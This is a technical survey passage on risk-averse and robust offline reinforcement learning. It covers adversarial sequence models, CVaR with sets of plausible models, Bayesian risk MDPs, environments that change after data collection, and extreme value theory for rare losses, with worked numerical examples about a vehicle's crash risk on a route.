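Overestimates get a weight of $1-\kappa$, and underestimates get a weight of $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the best estimate is the mean. It approaches the lowest observed value as $\kappa$ approaches zero and the highest as $\kappa$ approaches one. Tang and colleagues use $\kappa = 0.01$ for the opponent's replies and $0.99$ for the agent's own later choices. They then replace the recorded returns with the learned values and train an ordinary Decision Transformer.

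The minimum covers the opponent's recorded actions and does not cover chance. An analyst could still treat chance as the opponent's move, for example by letting an imaginary opponent decide whether B wins or loses. The value of B would then be $0.99\times(-30)+0.01\times 20 = -29.5$. A loss that happened once in a thousand times would have a weight of

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99 + 0.999\times 0.01} = 9\%,$$

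about ninety times its probability. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, this weight approaches 100%, so any recorded loss counts as certain, however rare it is. A loss missing from the records still counts for nothing.

If the analyst leaves chance in the environment's transitions, the estimate is too high instead of too low. The regression at $0.99$ covers everything after the opponent's reply, including luck, so it treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could choose. The value of B then becomes $0.99\times 20 + 0.01\times(-30) = 19.5$. The same gamble, whose mean is −5, is therefore valued at −29.5 or 19.5 depending on how the analyst models chance. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm ignores randomness in the transitions, which were deterministic in all their tests.

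Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, extend the method to games with random transitions. Their version, CART, adds an ordinary average over next states. If $b$ is the opponent's action, then

$$\bar Q(s,a,b) = E\big[r + V(s')\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = \min_b \bar Q(s,a,b), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

In their example, a risky action gives a payoff of 5 with probability 90% and 15 with probability 10%, if the opponent replies well and the agent then plays well. Its value is $0.9\times 5 + 0.1\times 15 = 6$, less than the certain 8 from a safe action. ARDT's estimate for the risky action approaches 15 as its regressions become more extreme, so ARDT wrongly chooses the risky action.

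| Test | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, opponent plays optimally 30% of the time | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Connect Four, 70% of the time | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| Connect Four, always | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Simulated hopping robot, worst of eight opponents | 112 | 67 | 478 |

In Connect Four, a win scores 1 and a loss −1. ARDT did better than the other two methods against imperfect opponents, but all three lost almost every game against a perfect one. The last row shows ARDT's largest advantage in the robot tests, where it had the best worst-case return on five of the nine datasets. The researchers chose each method's target return by trying several against the opponents, which is impossible with recorded data alone. CART had the highest average return against an optimal opponent in five small synthetic games, where the data included every possible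 trajectory. Both methods protect against an opponent, but CART averages over chance, so it doesn't protect against bad luck.

### A risk measure on a single fitted model

CVaR, the mean return over the worst fraction of outcomes, protects against bad luck only if the model contains the bad outcomes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that plans its route from fixed data. The short road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the chance of crashing on this road is $1-0.9^3 = 27\%$. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the trip, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short road's mean return is 20.4. A detour of 26 steps avoids the hazards and always returns 14.

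An agent that maximises mean return should take the short road, but one that uses CVaR at 10% should take the detour, because the worst tenth of trips on the short road all end in a crash and return about −12.

The records contain 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell, but only $k$ of each hazardous cell, with $k$ between 1 and 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first maximised the mean return under the estimated crash chances and nearly always took the short road. The second maximised CVaR under the same estimates. When the records contained no crashes for the hazards on a road, it estimated their crash chances as zero, so its CVaR estimate included no crashes from them and it drove straight into them. When $k = 4$, there is a 28% chance that the records contain no crashes for any of the three hazards on a given road.

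The third agent used CVaR with a set of plausible crash chances for each cell. As in the earlier sets based on likelihood, a crash chance belongs to the set if it makes the records at least $\lambda$ times as likely as the best estimate does. With $\lambda = 0.15$ and no recorded crashes, the upper limit is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. Three cells with twenty observations each could still have a combined crash chance of 25%, more than enough to fill the worst tenth of trips. This agent took the detour at every value of $k$ and never crashed.

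In terms of returns, its decision rule is

$$\max_\pi\,\max_z\left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max_{M\in\,\mathcal{U}_\lambda} E_M\big[(z-G)^+\big]\right\}.$$

This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, with the average shortfall taken under the worst plausible model. The tail size $\alpha$, here 10%, sets the amount of protection against chance, and the cut-off $\lambda$ sets the amount against lack of knowledge. (Löhr and colleagues call these $\tau$ and $\alpha$, respectively.) At $\lambda = 1$ the set of plausible models contains only the best estimate, and the rule reduces to ordinary CVaR. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule maximises the mean return under the worst plausible model, as in a robust Markov decision process. The agent has to choose $z$ before it knows the worst model, so the result is a lower bound on CVaR under that model.

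The cautious rule's perfect safety record depends on having enough data to show that the detour is safe. Even with 1,000 crash-free observations per cell, the detour's worst plausible crash chance is 4.6%, because small doubts about 25 cells add up. With only 100, it would be 38%. Crashes late on the long detour also count as worse than crashes on the short road, so the rule would then choose the short road and crash in 27% of drives.

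Löhr and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated patients who were healthy, had flu or had sepsis. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried a loss of 20, and appropriate care carried a loss of at most 2. For each new patient, their method counts the similar patients in the training data and enlarges the set of plausible diagnoses when there are few. Compared with a standard predictor, it reduced the CVaR of the loss from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean loss from 1.63 to 1.97. When the training data contained no sepsis, its CVaR was still 6.9, while a predictor trained to avoid large recorded losses did as badly as the standard one. When the training data included more examples of an unusual form of sepsis, the standard predictor's CVaR fell to 7.4 and most of the method's advantage disappeared. The method relies on a neural network to judge which patients are similar, and its sets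 do not yet have a formal guarantee.

### Other ways to combine the two

*One Risk to Rule Them All*, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), uses a single risk measure for both kinds of uncertainty. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state. At each step it draws possible next states from the whole ensemble, then trains the policy mainly on the worst of them. An action gets a low value if its outcomes are random or if the networks disagree about them.

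Bayesian risk Markov decision processes instead apply the risk measure only to lack of knowledge. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, proposed them as a less conservative alternative to guarding against the worst model. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use the recursion

$$V(s) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,\theta}\Big(r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,E_\theta\big[V(S')\big]\Big),$$

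where $\theta$ stands for the unknown model and CVaR covers its posterior distribution. Inside the brackets, chance enters only through an average. They prove that the resulting value is too low by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of records $N$, so four times as much data halves the pessimism. The shortfall is also proportional to how much chance varies the value of the next state. The two kinds of uncertainty are therefore linked, since a noisier environment takes more records to learn.

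This recursion draws a new model at every step, although the real environment stays the same. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead computes the mean return of a whole trajectory under each model, then applies the risk measure across models. According to the paper, a risk measure applied at every step can also give different values when the same rewards arrive in a different order, which makes the measure harder to interpret.

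*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) uses two risk measures. The inner one summarises the outcomes that chance could produce under each model, and the outer one summarises the results across models. An analyst can choose the level of caution for each measure separately.

The table below applies these approaches to the vehicle's route after five crash-free trips. It treats each trip as a single step and uses CVaR at 25% throughout. The Bayesian rows use a prior in which every per-trip crash probability is equally likely.

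| Treatment of chance | Treatment of lack of knowledge | Used by | After five crash-free trips | With unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | None | CVaR on a single fitted model | 20 | −67.4 |
| Mean | CVaR across models | Wang and Zhou | −18.4 | −1.9 |
| CVaR of both mixed together | Same measure | Rigter and colleagues | −48.6 | −67.4 |
| CVaR within each model | CVaR across models | *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* | −96.8 | −67.4 |
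| CVaR | Worst plausible model, λ = 0.15 | Löhr and colleagues | −100 | −67.4 |

Two of the measures make the route look safer after five trips than it does with unlimited records. CVaR on a single fitted model does so by a wide margin. The mixed measure does so by less, because the average crash chance across the models, 14.3%, is still below the true 18.2%. With unlimited records, the Bayesian risk value equals the mean, −1.9, so a thoroughly studied policy can score well on it even if it crashes often.

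Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also protect the mean return. They start from a common method that trains many networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lowest estimate. This minimum can come from a different network for each action, which is too pessimistic for a policy that mixes actions. Suppose one network values braking at 10 and swerving at 0, and another gives the opposite values. For a policy that does each half the time, the separate minimums give a value of 0, although both networks would value the policy at 5. Their algorithm, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic, uses a set of plausible combinations of values instead:

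$$\min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(a).$$

If the set is a box that treats each action separately, the algorithm is equivalent to the older method. An ellipsoid, or the set of all mixtures of the networks' estimates, preserves the links between actions. Chenreddy and Delage report that the algorithm is more robust than ensemble methods on small problems and on ones with continuous states. They also warn that, without extra safeguards in training, the estimates can collapse to a single point. The algorithm would then measure no uncertainty from lack of data, however few records there were.

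### What a combined figure hides

An objection to 1R2R is that a low value doesn't tell the analyst whether the environment is dangerous or the records are thin. Rigter and colleagues' own formula makes this precise. Suppose that chance spreads the next state with a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$, that the networks' predictions of its mean differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$, and that both spreads are normally distributed. If value changes in proportion to the next state, with slope $K$, then

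$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \bar V - |K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}\;\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\bar V$ is the value at the average prediction, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the sum of the two variances matters. With $K=1$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, an action with $\sigma_A = 5$ and $\sigma_E = 0$ loses 8.8 from its value, and so does an action with $\sigma_A = 0$ and $\sigma_E = 5$.

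This is reasonable for a single, immediate decision. Suppose one analyst knows that the chance of a crash on the route is 18.2% per trip. A second analyst thinks two models are equally likely, one with no crashes and one with a 36.4% chance of a crash per trip. Both should put the chance of a crash on the next trip at 18.2%, and both get a CVaR at 25% of −67.4.

The two situations differ as soon as there is more than one trip. If 100 vehicles use the route, the first analyst can expect about 18 crashes, while the second can expect either none or about 36. In the worst quarter of cases, the mean return per vehicle averages about −8 for the first analyst and −28 for the second. Applying CVaR within each model would also have revealed the difference, since the first analyst gets −67.4 and the second gets 20 under one model and −100 under the other. The second analyst would therefore benefit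 greatly from more records.

The same problem arises within a single long trajectory, because chance varies from step to step but a mistaken belief can affect every step in the same way. Suppose each of twenty steps adds an uncertain amount to the return, with a standard deviation of 1. If the uncertainty is independent chance, the errors partly cancel and CVaR at 10% is 7.8 below the mean. If it comes from one unknown quantity that is the same at every step, CVaR is 35.1 below the mean. A nested measure such as the one in 1R2R subtracts 1.755 at each step, which gives 35.1 in both cases. This is correct for the shared unknown, but it overstates the shortfall from independent chance by more than a factor of four.

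In Rigter and colleagues' experiments, the main source of danger changed from task to task. In a simulated currency exchange with random rates, 1R2R's CVaR at 10% was 64.0. Replacing the ensemble with one network, which removes the protection against lack of knowledge, lowered it only to 61.3. Keeping the ensemble but removing the risk measure, which removes the protection against both kinds of uncertainty, lowered it to 31.4, so most of the danger came from chance. In simulated robots with no randomness, training with one network broke down on some datasets because of lack of knowledge. 1R2R handled both, which supports using a combined measure to choose a policy. But the researchers only found out which source mattered by retraining the algorithm and running the resulting policies, and they also tuned its settings by running policies in the simulator.

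An analyst can avoid the retraining by separately reporting the average variance within each network's predictions, which estimates chance, and the variance between the networks' means, which estimates lack of knowledge. However, where a state and action appear only once, both figures depend on what the networks have learned from other states. If every network was trained on the same five crash-free trips, both variances could be close to zero.

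## Environments that change after the data are collected

When winter raises the chance of a crash at each place on the route from 1% to 2%, the chance of a crash per trip rises from 18.2% to 33.2%. VaR at 25% falls from 20 to −100 because more than a quarter of trips end in a crash.

An environment can change abruptly, once, between recording and deployment, as when winter arrives or a treatment developed for one population is given to another. It can also change gradually, as when the tastes of an online shop's customers shift. Sometimes the policy causes the change. For example, a robot that moves vigorously wears out its motors. The environment can also change during a trajectory, so that the last decisions take place in a different environment from the first.

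### Why more old data does not help

A road that becomes more dangerous in winter can have the same summer records as one that doesn't, so collecting more summer records would not help distinguish them.

Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*, bound how far transition probabilities estimated from fixed data could be from the true ones in a changed environment. Their bound is the sum of three terms. One is the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks as records accumulate. The other two measure changes in the transition probabilities and in the long-run frequencies of states and actions, and neither depends on the number of records.

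An analyst who wants a worst case for the new environment therefore has to assume a limit on the change. Past changes can inform that limit, but only if the analyst assumes that future changes will resemble them.

### Widening the confidence band

The simplest assumption, used by Chandak and colleagues, is that for every return $z$, the probability of a return of $z$ or less changes by at most $\epsilon$. They raise the upper edge of their confidence band for the recorded environment by $\epsilon$ and lower its lower edge by $\epsilon$, keeping both between 0 and 1. If the original band had 95% coverage and the assumption holds, the wider band has at least 95% coverage in the new environment.

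If the chance of a crash rises by one percentage point at each place on the route, the chance of a crash over the whole route rises from 18.2% to 33.2%, so $\epsilon$ must be 0.15. With 10,000 recorded trips, the upper bound on the route's crash chance then rises from 18.8% to 33.8%, and the lower bound on the mean return falls from −2.6 to −20.6.

The value of $\epsilon$ describes whole trajectories, but people usually find it easier to judge how much a single step might change. The same one-point rise requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 for a route with one hazardous place and 0.047 for a route with five. An $\epsilon$ that seems large for one decision can therefore be far too small for a sequence of twenty.

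The wider band also allows a share $\epsilon$ of all trajectories to have the lowest return assumed possible. For any tail no larger than $\epsilon$, the lower bounds on VaR and CVaR therefore equal that return, whatever the records contain. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the bound on CVaR at 10% is −100 even if none of a million recorded trips ended in a crash. The method works well only for means and large tails.

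### Forecasting the distribution of returns

If the environment drifted while the records accumulated, the analyst can try to extend the trend. Chandak and colleagues assume that, at each return $z$, the probability of a return of $z$ or less follows a smooth curve over time:

$$F_i(z) = \phi(i)^\top w_z.$$

Here $i$ is the position of the trajectory in time, $\phi(i)$ is a list of functions chosen in advance, such as sine waves, and $w_z$ is a list of unknown coefficients. Each recorded trajectory, with its importance weight, gives one noisy estimate of $F_i(z)$. For each of several key returns $z$, the method fits the curve to these estimates by least squares and extends it into the future. It then finds a margin of error with the wild bootstrap, which randomly alters the errors around the fitted curve, refits the curve and repeats this many times. The intervals have only approximate coverage.

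Suppose the chance of a crash at each place rose steadily from 1% to 2% over 1,000 recorded trips. About 26.0% of those trips would end in a crash, but the next trip would have a 33.2% chance of one. A straight line fitted to the crashes predicts about 33.5% for that trip, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, twice the standard error of the overall crash rate. Extending the line by another 1,000 trips gives 48.5%, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true chance would then be 45.6% if the danger kept rising to 3% per place, but 33.2% if it levelled off at 2%. The standard error does not account for the possibility that the trend stops.

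Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that recommends one of five items to a user whose interests change. The behaviour policy chose items at random for 1,000 episodes, and the target policy was close to the best one for episode 1,001. They ran 30 trials at each speed of change. When interests stayed the same, the ordinary band and the forecast band both roughly contained the true distribution, and the ordinary band was narrower. As interests changed faster, the ordinary band became badly wrong. The forecast band was more accurate, but it grew wider. The forecast covered only the next episode, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work further ahead.

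### How much old data to keep

Discarding old records is another way to handle drift, and it doesn't require a formula for the trend. In the example of 1,000 trips with rising danger, an analyst could estimate the next trip's crash chance from only the most recent trips:

| Trips used | Standard error from chance | Error from drift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 4.7 points | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
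| Last 300 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| All 1,000 | 1.4 points | 7.3 points | 7.4 points |

Keeping more trips reduces the noise but makes the estimate more out of date. About 300 trips is best here, but the analyst has to know how fast the danger is rising to work that out.

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, prove a similar result for learned models of physical systems. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action. They bound its error by a multiple of the standard deviation plus a multiple of the total drift since the oldest retained record. The standard deviation depends on where the data lie, and outdated data lower it just as much as recent data. A model trained on all the data can therefore give very small standard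 deviations for predictions that are no longer accurate.

They also bound the total return that a learner loses compared with the best policy for each episode. If it keeps the last $p$ of $N$ episodes and the total drift is $P$, the loss grows at most as

$$N\sqrt{\frac{g^3}{p}} + g\,p^{3/2}P,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the length of an episode, where $g$ measures how hard the system is to learn. If $g$ is treated as constant, the best $p$ is proportional to $\sqrt{N/P}$, so four times as much drift halves the amount of data worth keeping.

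Iten and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with weakening motors and on a radio-controlled car that had to slide into a parking space. The car's maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14. After 30 episodes, a learner that had kept all its data could not park the car, while one that periodically emptied its memory could. Both learners were still collecting data, but an analyst with a fixed dataset cannot replace what is discarded. Discarding data does the most harm to estimates of rare outcomes. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand per trip has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 trips, but only a 26% chance if only the last 300 are kept.

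### Changes that repeat

Recent records are not always the most relevant. Before a second winter, trips from the first winter may be more useful than trips from last month. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use this idea for single decisions, such as which video to recommend. Their estimator adds a second weight to each record:

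$$\frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{the record and the future date share a time feature}\}}{\text{share of records with that feature}}.$$

The feature might be the season or the day of the week. If a quarter of the recorded trips took place in winter, each winter trip gets a weight of 4 and the others get 0. A regression model fitted to all the records corrects for differences the feature does not capture. Narrower features make the matching records more similar to the future date but leave fewer of them. Splitting the year into quarters doubles the standard error because only a quarter of the data remains.

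In a simulation with eight seasons, Shimizu and colleagues used one year of data to estimate a policy's value in the next. Their method was clearly more accurate than others when rewards depended strongly on the season, but about equally accurate when the season had little effect. They also trained recommendation policies on a month of logs from a video app and estimated the policies' value in the following month. They measured value as the fraction of a video's length that users watched, which can exceed 1 if users replay it. The best version of their method scored 1.67, compared with 1.39 for a method that extends past trends and 1.48 for a regression method that ignores change. Over ten runs, these scores had standard deviations of 0.63, 0.59 and 0.31, so the advantage over the regression method could be due to chance.

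The estimator predicts a mean. To estimate a tail, an analyst could use the same weights when counting the trips with a return below a given value, but this would still assume that the next winter will be like the last.

### Changes that the policy causes

All the methods so far assume that the environment would change in the same way under any policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It describes a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which reduces all later rewards. If each run reduces them by 1%, running is better than walking on any given day, but over 100 days, always running earns a total of 634 and always walking earns 800. A method that assumes the wear would happen under any policy would wrongly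 rank running every day above walking every day.

Records from a robot that mostly walked show little wear, so extending their trend would make a running policy look safer than it is. The method in the paper, OPEN, corrects for this in four steps:

1. It uses importance weights to estimate how well the target policy would have done in each recorded episode.
2. It applies the previous episode's importance weight to each estimate. This corrects for the wear that the target policy, instead of the behaviour policy, would have caused in that previous episode.
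3. It fits a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one.
4. It applies the rule repeatedly to forecast performance after deployment.

The estimates of current performance used in step 3 are very noisy, and noise in the input of a regression makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If true performance is close to 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, ordinary least squares would estimate that 49.5% of performance carries over to the next day when the true figure is 99%. OPEN therefore uses instrumental-variable regression, which first predicts each day's performance from the day before and then uses the smoother prediction as the input. Chandak and colleagues prove that, if the rules are linear, the estimate converges to the true relationship.

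The method mainly assumes that the way performance changes stays fixed and that past performance contains enough information to predict the next change. A motor that runs normally until it suddenly breaks would violate this assumption. The double weighting also worsens the curse of horizon. If drivers toss a coin at each of twenty places, two consecutive completed trips both match the target policy in only about one in a trillion pairs.

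The experiments tested OPEN on the walking robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, a diabetes simulator with a changing patient, and a simulation of air ambulances that wear out as demand changes, with 30 trials for each rate of change. OPEN often predicted future performance better than methods that ignored change or attributed it to outside causes, but its errors could still be large when the environment changed quickly. OPEN forecasts the mean return, so it can show that a policy will cause damage, but it doesn't estimate how bad the worst trajectories will be.

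### Changes during a trajectory

In Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the decision-maker knows the present environment and a limit on how fast it can change, but not the direction of the change. The limit on the transition probabilities is

$$W_1\big(T_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le L\,|t-t'|.$$

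$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Rewards have a similar limit. Unlike sets that only reweight recorded outcomes, a set based on $W_1$ can include a new type of crash if its consequences are close enough to those of known outcomes.

The set of plausible models therefore widens with every step into the future. Suppose the crash chance is 1% at the first place on the route and can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points from one place to the next. It could reach 2.9% by the twentieth place. The chance of a crash during the trip would then be 32.6%, nearly double what it would be if every place had a 1% chance, and the mean return would be −19.1.

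Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search, looks ahead through a tree of possible actions and outcomes. It picks the best action at each decision and the worst permitted model at each transition. To keep the calculation manageable, it limits how far each future model can be from the present one, but not how much the model can change between consecutive steps. The worst case could therefore include a gale that blows from the left at one moment and from the right at the next. The resulting estimate is more cautious, but still a lower bound if the search covers the whole trajectory. The algorithm takes the present model as known, so an analyst working from records would also have to allow for error in that model.

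Sometimes only the observations change. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose position readings are wrong by an unknown amount. Its method, FORL, forecasts the error from past errors and combines the forecast with evidence from the robot's movements. For example, if a robot in a maze moves three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall.

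The errors came from five real time series. In a medium-sized maze, FORL scored 74.1 on average, compared with 37.2 for forecasting alone and 10.0 for a policy that ignored the errors. FORL also outperformed both alternatives when the error changed every 50 steps within an episode. The scores are averages, so they show that the policy adapts well but do not bound its worst runs.

### Training with a set of changed environments

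A robust Markov decision process can also protect against a jump, if the analyst makes its set of models large enough to include the new environment. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea when there are few records from the environment of interest and many from a similar one, such as an imperfect simulator. For each simulator record, the method considers every next state within a distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded one and uses the lowest value among them. If these sets contain every next state that the real environment could produce, the method does not overestimate values. Making the sets larger than this requires also protects against later changes.

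A larger $\epsilon$ makes the estimates more pessimistic. If the value of a state changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the method can underestimate values by up to $2\gamma\epsilon K/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\,\epsilon K$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The practical algorithm, DROCO, replaces the fixed distance with the predictions of several neural networks trained on the real records. The researchers tested it on 16 datasets from simulated robots, with additional data from robots whose joints had a restricted range. DROCO scored 69.1 on average, compared with 60.6 for the best earlier method. The researchers then changed a running robot after training. Mildly restricting its joints lowered DROCO's score by 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while two earlier methods lost more than half of their scores. Mildly changing its body shape lowered DROCO's score by 42.1% and the other two methods' scores by 62.4%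 and 78.9%. The researchers attribute the larger drop from the body change to the training data, which included restricted joints but no altered bodies.

These results are good evidence that the training makes policies less fragile, but they don't establish a worst case. More records would bring the neural networks' predictions closer together and shrink the set, but the environment could still change just as much after deployment.

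### Choosing the permitted amount of change

Critics can fairly object that the assumed limit decides the answer. The table shows this for the route, for an analyst who knows the summer crash chance exactly:

| Highest permitted crash chance per place | Crash chance per trip | Mean return | VaR at 25% | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 18.2% | −1.9 | 20 | −67.4 |
| 1.2% | 21.5% | −5.7 | 20 | −83.0 |
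| 1.5% | 26.1% | −11.3 | −100 | −100 |
| 2.0% | 33.2% | −19.9 | −100 | −100 |
| 3.0% | 45.6% | −34.7 | −100 | −100 |

One reply is to report the whole table, or a curve drawn from it, instead of a single row. VaR at 25% drops to −100 once the crash chance at each place exceeds 1.43%. A safety board can then discuss whether winter could make each place 43% more dangerous, which is easier to judge than an abstract radius. Ada and colleagues drew such a curve by scaling their sensor errors from zero to full size. The simpler methods' scores dropped abruptly at a quarter of full size, while FORL's declined gradually. Testing only at full size would not have shown how small an error could sharply lower the simpler methods' scores.

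Past changes can help set the limit. If the records cover five winters, the analyst can see how much the danger rose in each. But the sample size is only five, even if each winter contains thousands of trips. If the next winter is comparable to the earlier ones, it has up to a one-in-six chance of being worse than all five, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Reducing that to one in twenty would take 19 winters. Some changes, such as a redesigned road, may have no precedent in the records.

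Monitoring after deployment can reveal that the limit was too low. Suppose the analyst assumed the crash chance would stay at 18.2% per trip, but it is now 33.2%. A statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 70 trips to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. About 23 of those trips would end in a crash, compared with 13 under the original assumption. Monitoring road temperature or near misses could give an earlier warning, if the analyst knows how they relate to crashes. Monitoring shortens the time people rely on a wrong estimate, but it cannot correct the estimate before the first trip.

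## Outcomes rarer than anything in the records

In about 90% of datasets with 1,000 trajectories, no recorded loss is as large as the loss that only one trajectory in 10,000 reaches. An analyst who estimates that loss directly from the records can only report the largest recorded loss, which is usually too small. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021), a study of single treatment decisions, finds that such estimates are strongly biased when the data contain, on average, less than one observation that extreme.

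Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that any guarantee about a region without data requires extra assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the near tail.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

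The usual method, peaks over threshold, works with losses. The loss $L$ is the return with its sign reversed, so larger is worse.

1. The analyst picks a high threshold $u$, such as the loss that 5% of trajectories exceed.
2. For each of the $k$ trajectories above the threshold, the analyst computes the excess, $L-u$.
3. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. This distribution has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and the chance that an excess is larger than $y$ is

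$$P(L-u>y \mid L>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

4. The analyst reads off the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories exceed, and the mean loss over that worst fraction:

$$\ell_\alpha = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{k}{n\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right], \qquad m_\alpha = \ell_\alpha+\frac{\sigma+\xi(\ell_\alpha-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, and $\alpha$ must be smaller than $k/n$. VaR and CVaR are $-\ell_\alpha$ and $-m_\alpha$.

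The shape determines how quickly large losses become rare. If it is negative, losses have an upper limit. If it is zero, the tail is exponential and the formulas take their limiting form, with $\ell_\alpha = u+\sigma\log(k/n\alpha)$. If it is positive, the tail is heavy. The mean loss in the tail is infinite when the shape is 1 or above.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from papers of 1974 and 1975, justifies this choice of curve. As the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss, the largest gap between the true distribution of excesses and a generalized Pareto distribution shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the losses to be in the "maximum domain of attraction" of an extreme value distribution, which means that as $n$ grows, the distribution of the largest of $n$ independent losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed, non-degenerate distribution (one not concentrated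 at a single point). Engelke and colleagues note that most well-known distributions meet this condition. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) adds that the generalized Pareto distribution is the only possible non-degenerate limit of the excesses.

The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be for a given dataset. A low threshold lets in ordinary variation that may not follow the curve, while a high one leaves few excesses to fit. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) automates the choice by testing the fit at 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of losses. With 1,000 trajectories, these leave about 210 to 20 excesses. Because the curve is only approximate at any finite threshold, the resulting CVaR estimate can be biased even with many excesses. *Bias-Corrected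 Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) estimates this bias and subtracts it.

### How much the shape matters

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trajectories exceed the threshold and the scale is 1. The table gives losses above the threshold for four possible shapes:

| Shape | Median excess | One-in-1,000 loss | One-in-10,000 loss | Mean of the worst one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.67 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
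| 0 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 9.5 | 27.5 | 47.5 |

Shape parameters of 0.1 and 0.4 give almost the same median excess, where the data are plentiful, but the one-in-10,000 loss is more than three times as large with 0.4.

Fifty excesses are too few to distinguish these two shapes reliably. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape has a variance of about $(1+\xi)^2/k$ in large samples. With 50 excesses, the standard error is 0.16 for a shape of 0.1 and 0.20 for a shape of 0.4. A test that wrongly rejects a true shape of 0.1 in 5% of datasets would detect a shape of 0.4 only about 59% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 144 excesses, or 2,900 trajectories at the same threshold. Hill's estimator has a smaller variance, but it assumes that the tail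 is heavy.

The error also grows with the distance of the extrapolation. *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives the relative error of an extrapolated quantile, for a fixed number of predictors, as proportional to

$$\frac{\log\big(k/(n\alpha)\big)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

In the example, the error for the one-in-10,000 loss is about four times the error for the one-in-100 loss. This slow, logarithmic growth is the method's main attraction, but it holds only if the curve is right. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) therefore allows for errors in the model as well as in its parameters.

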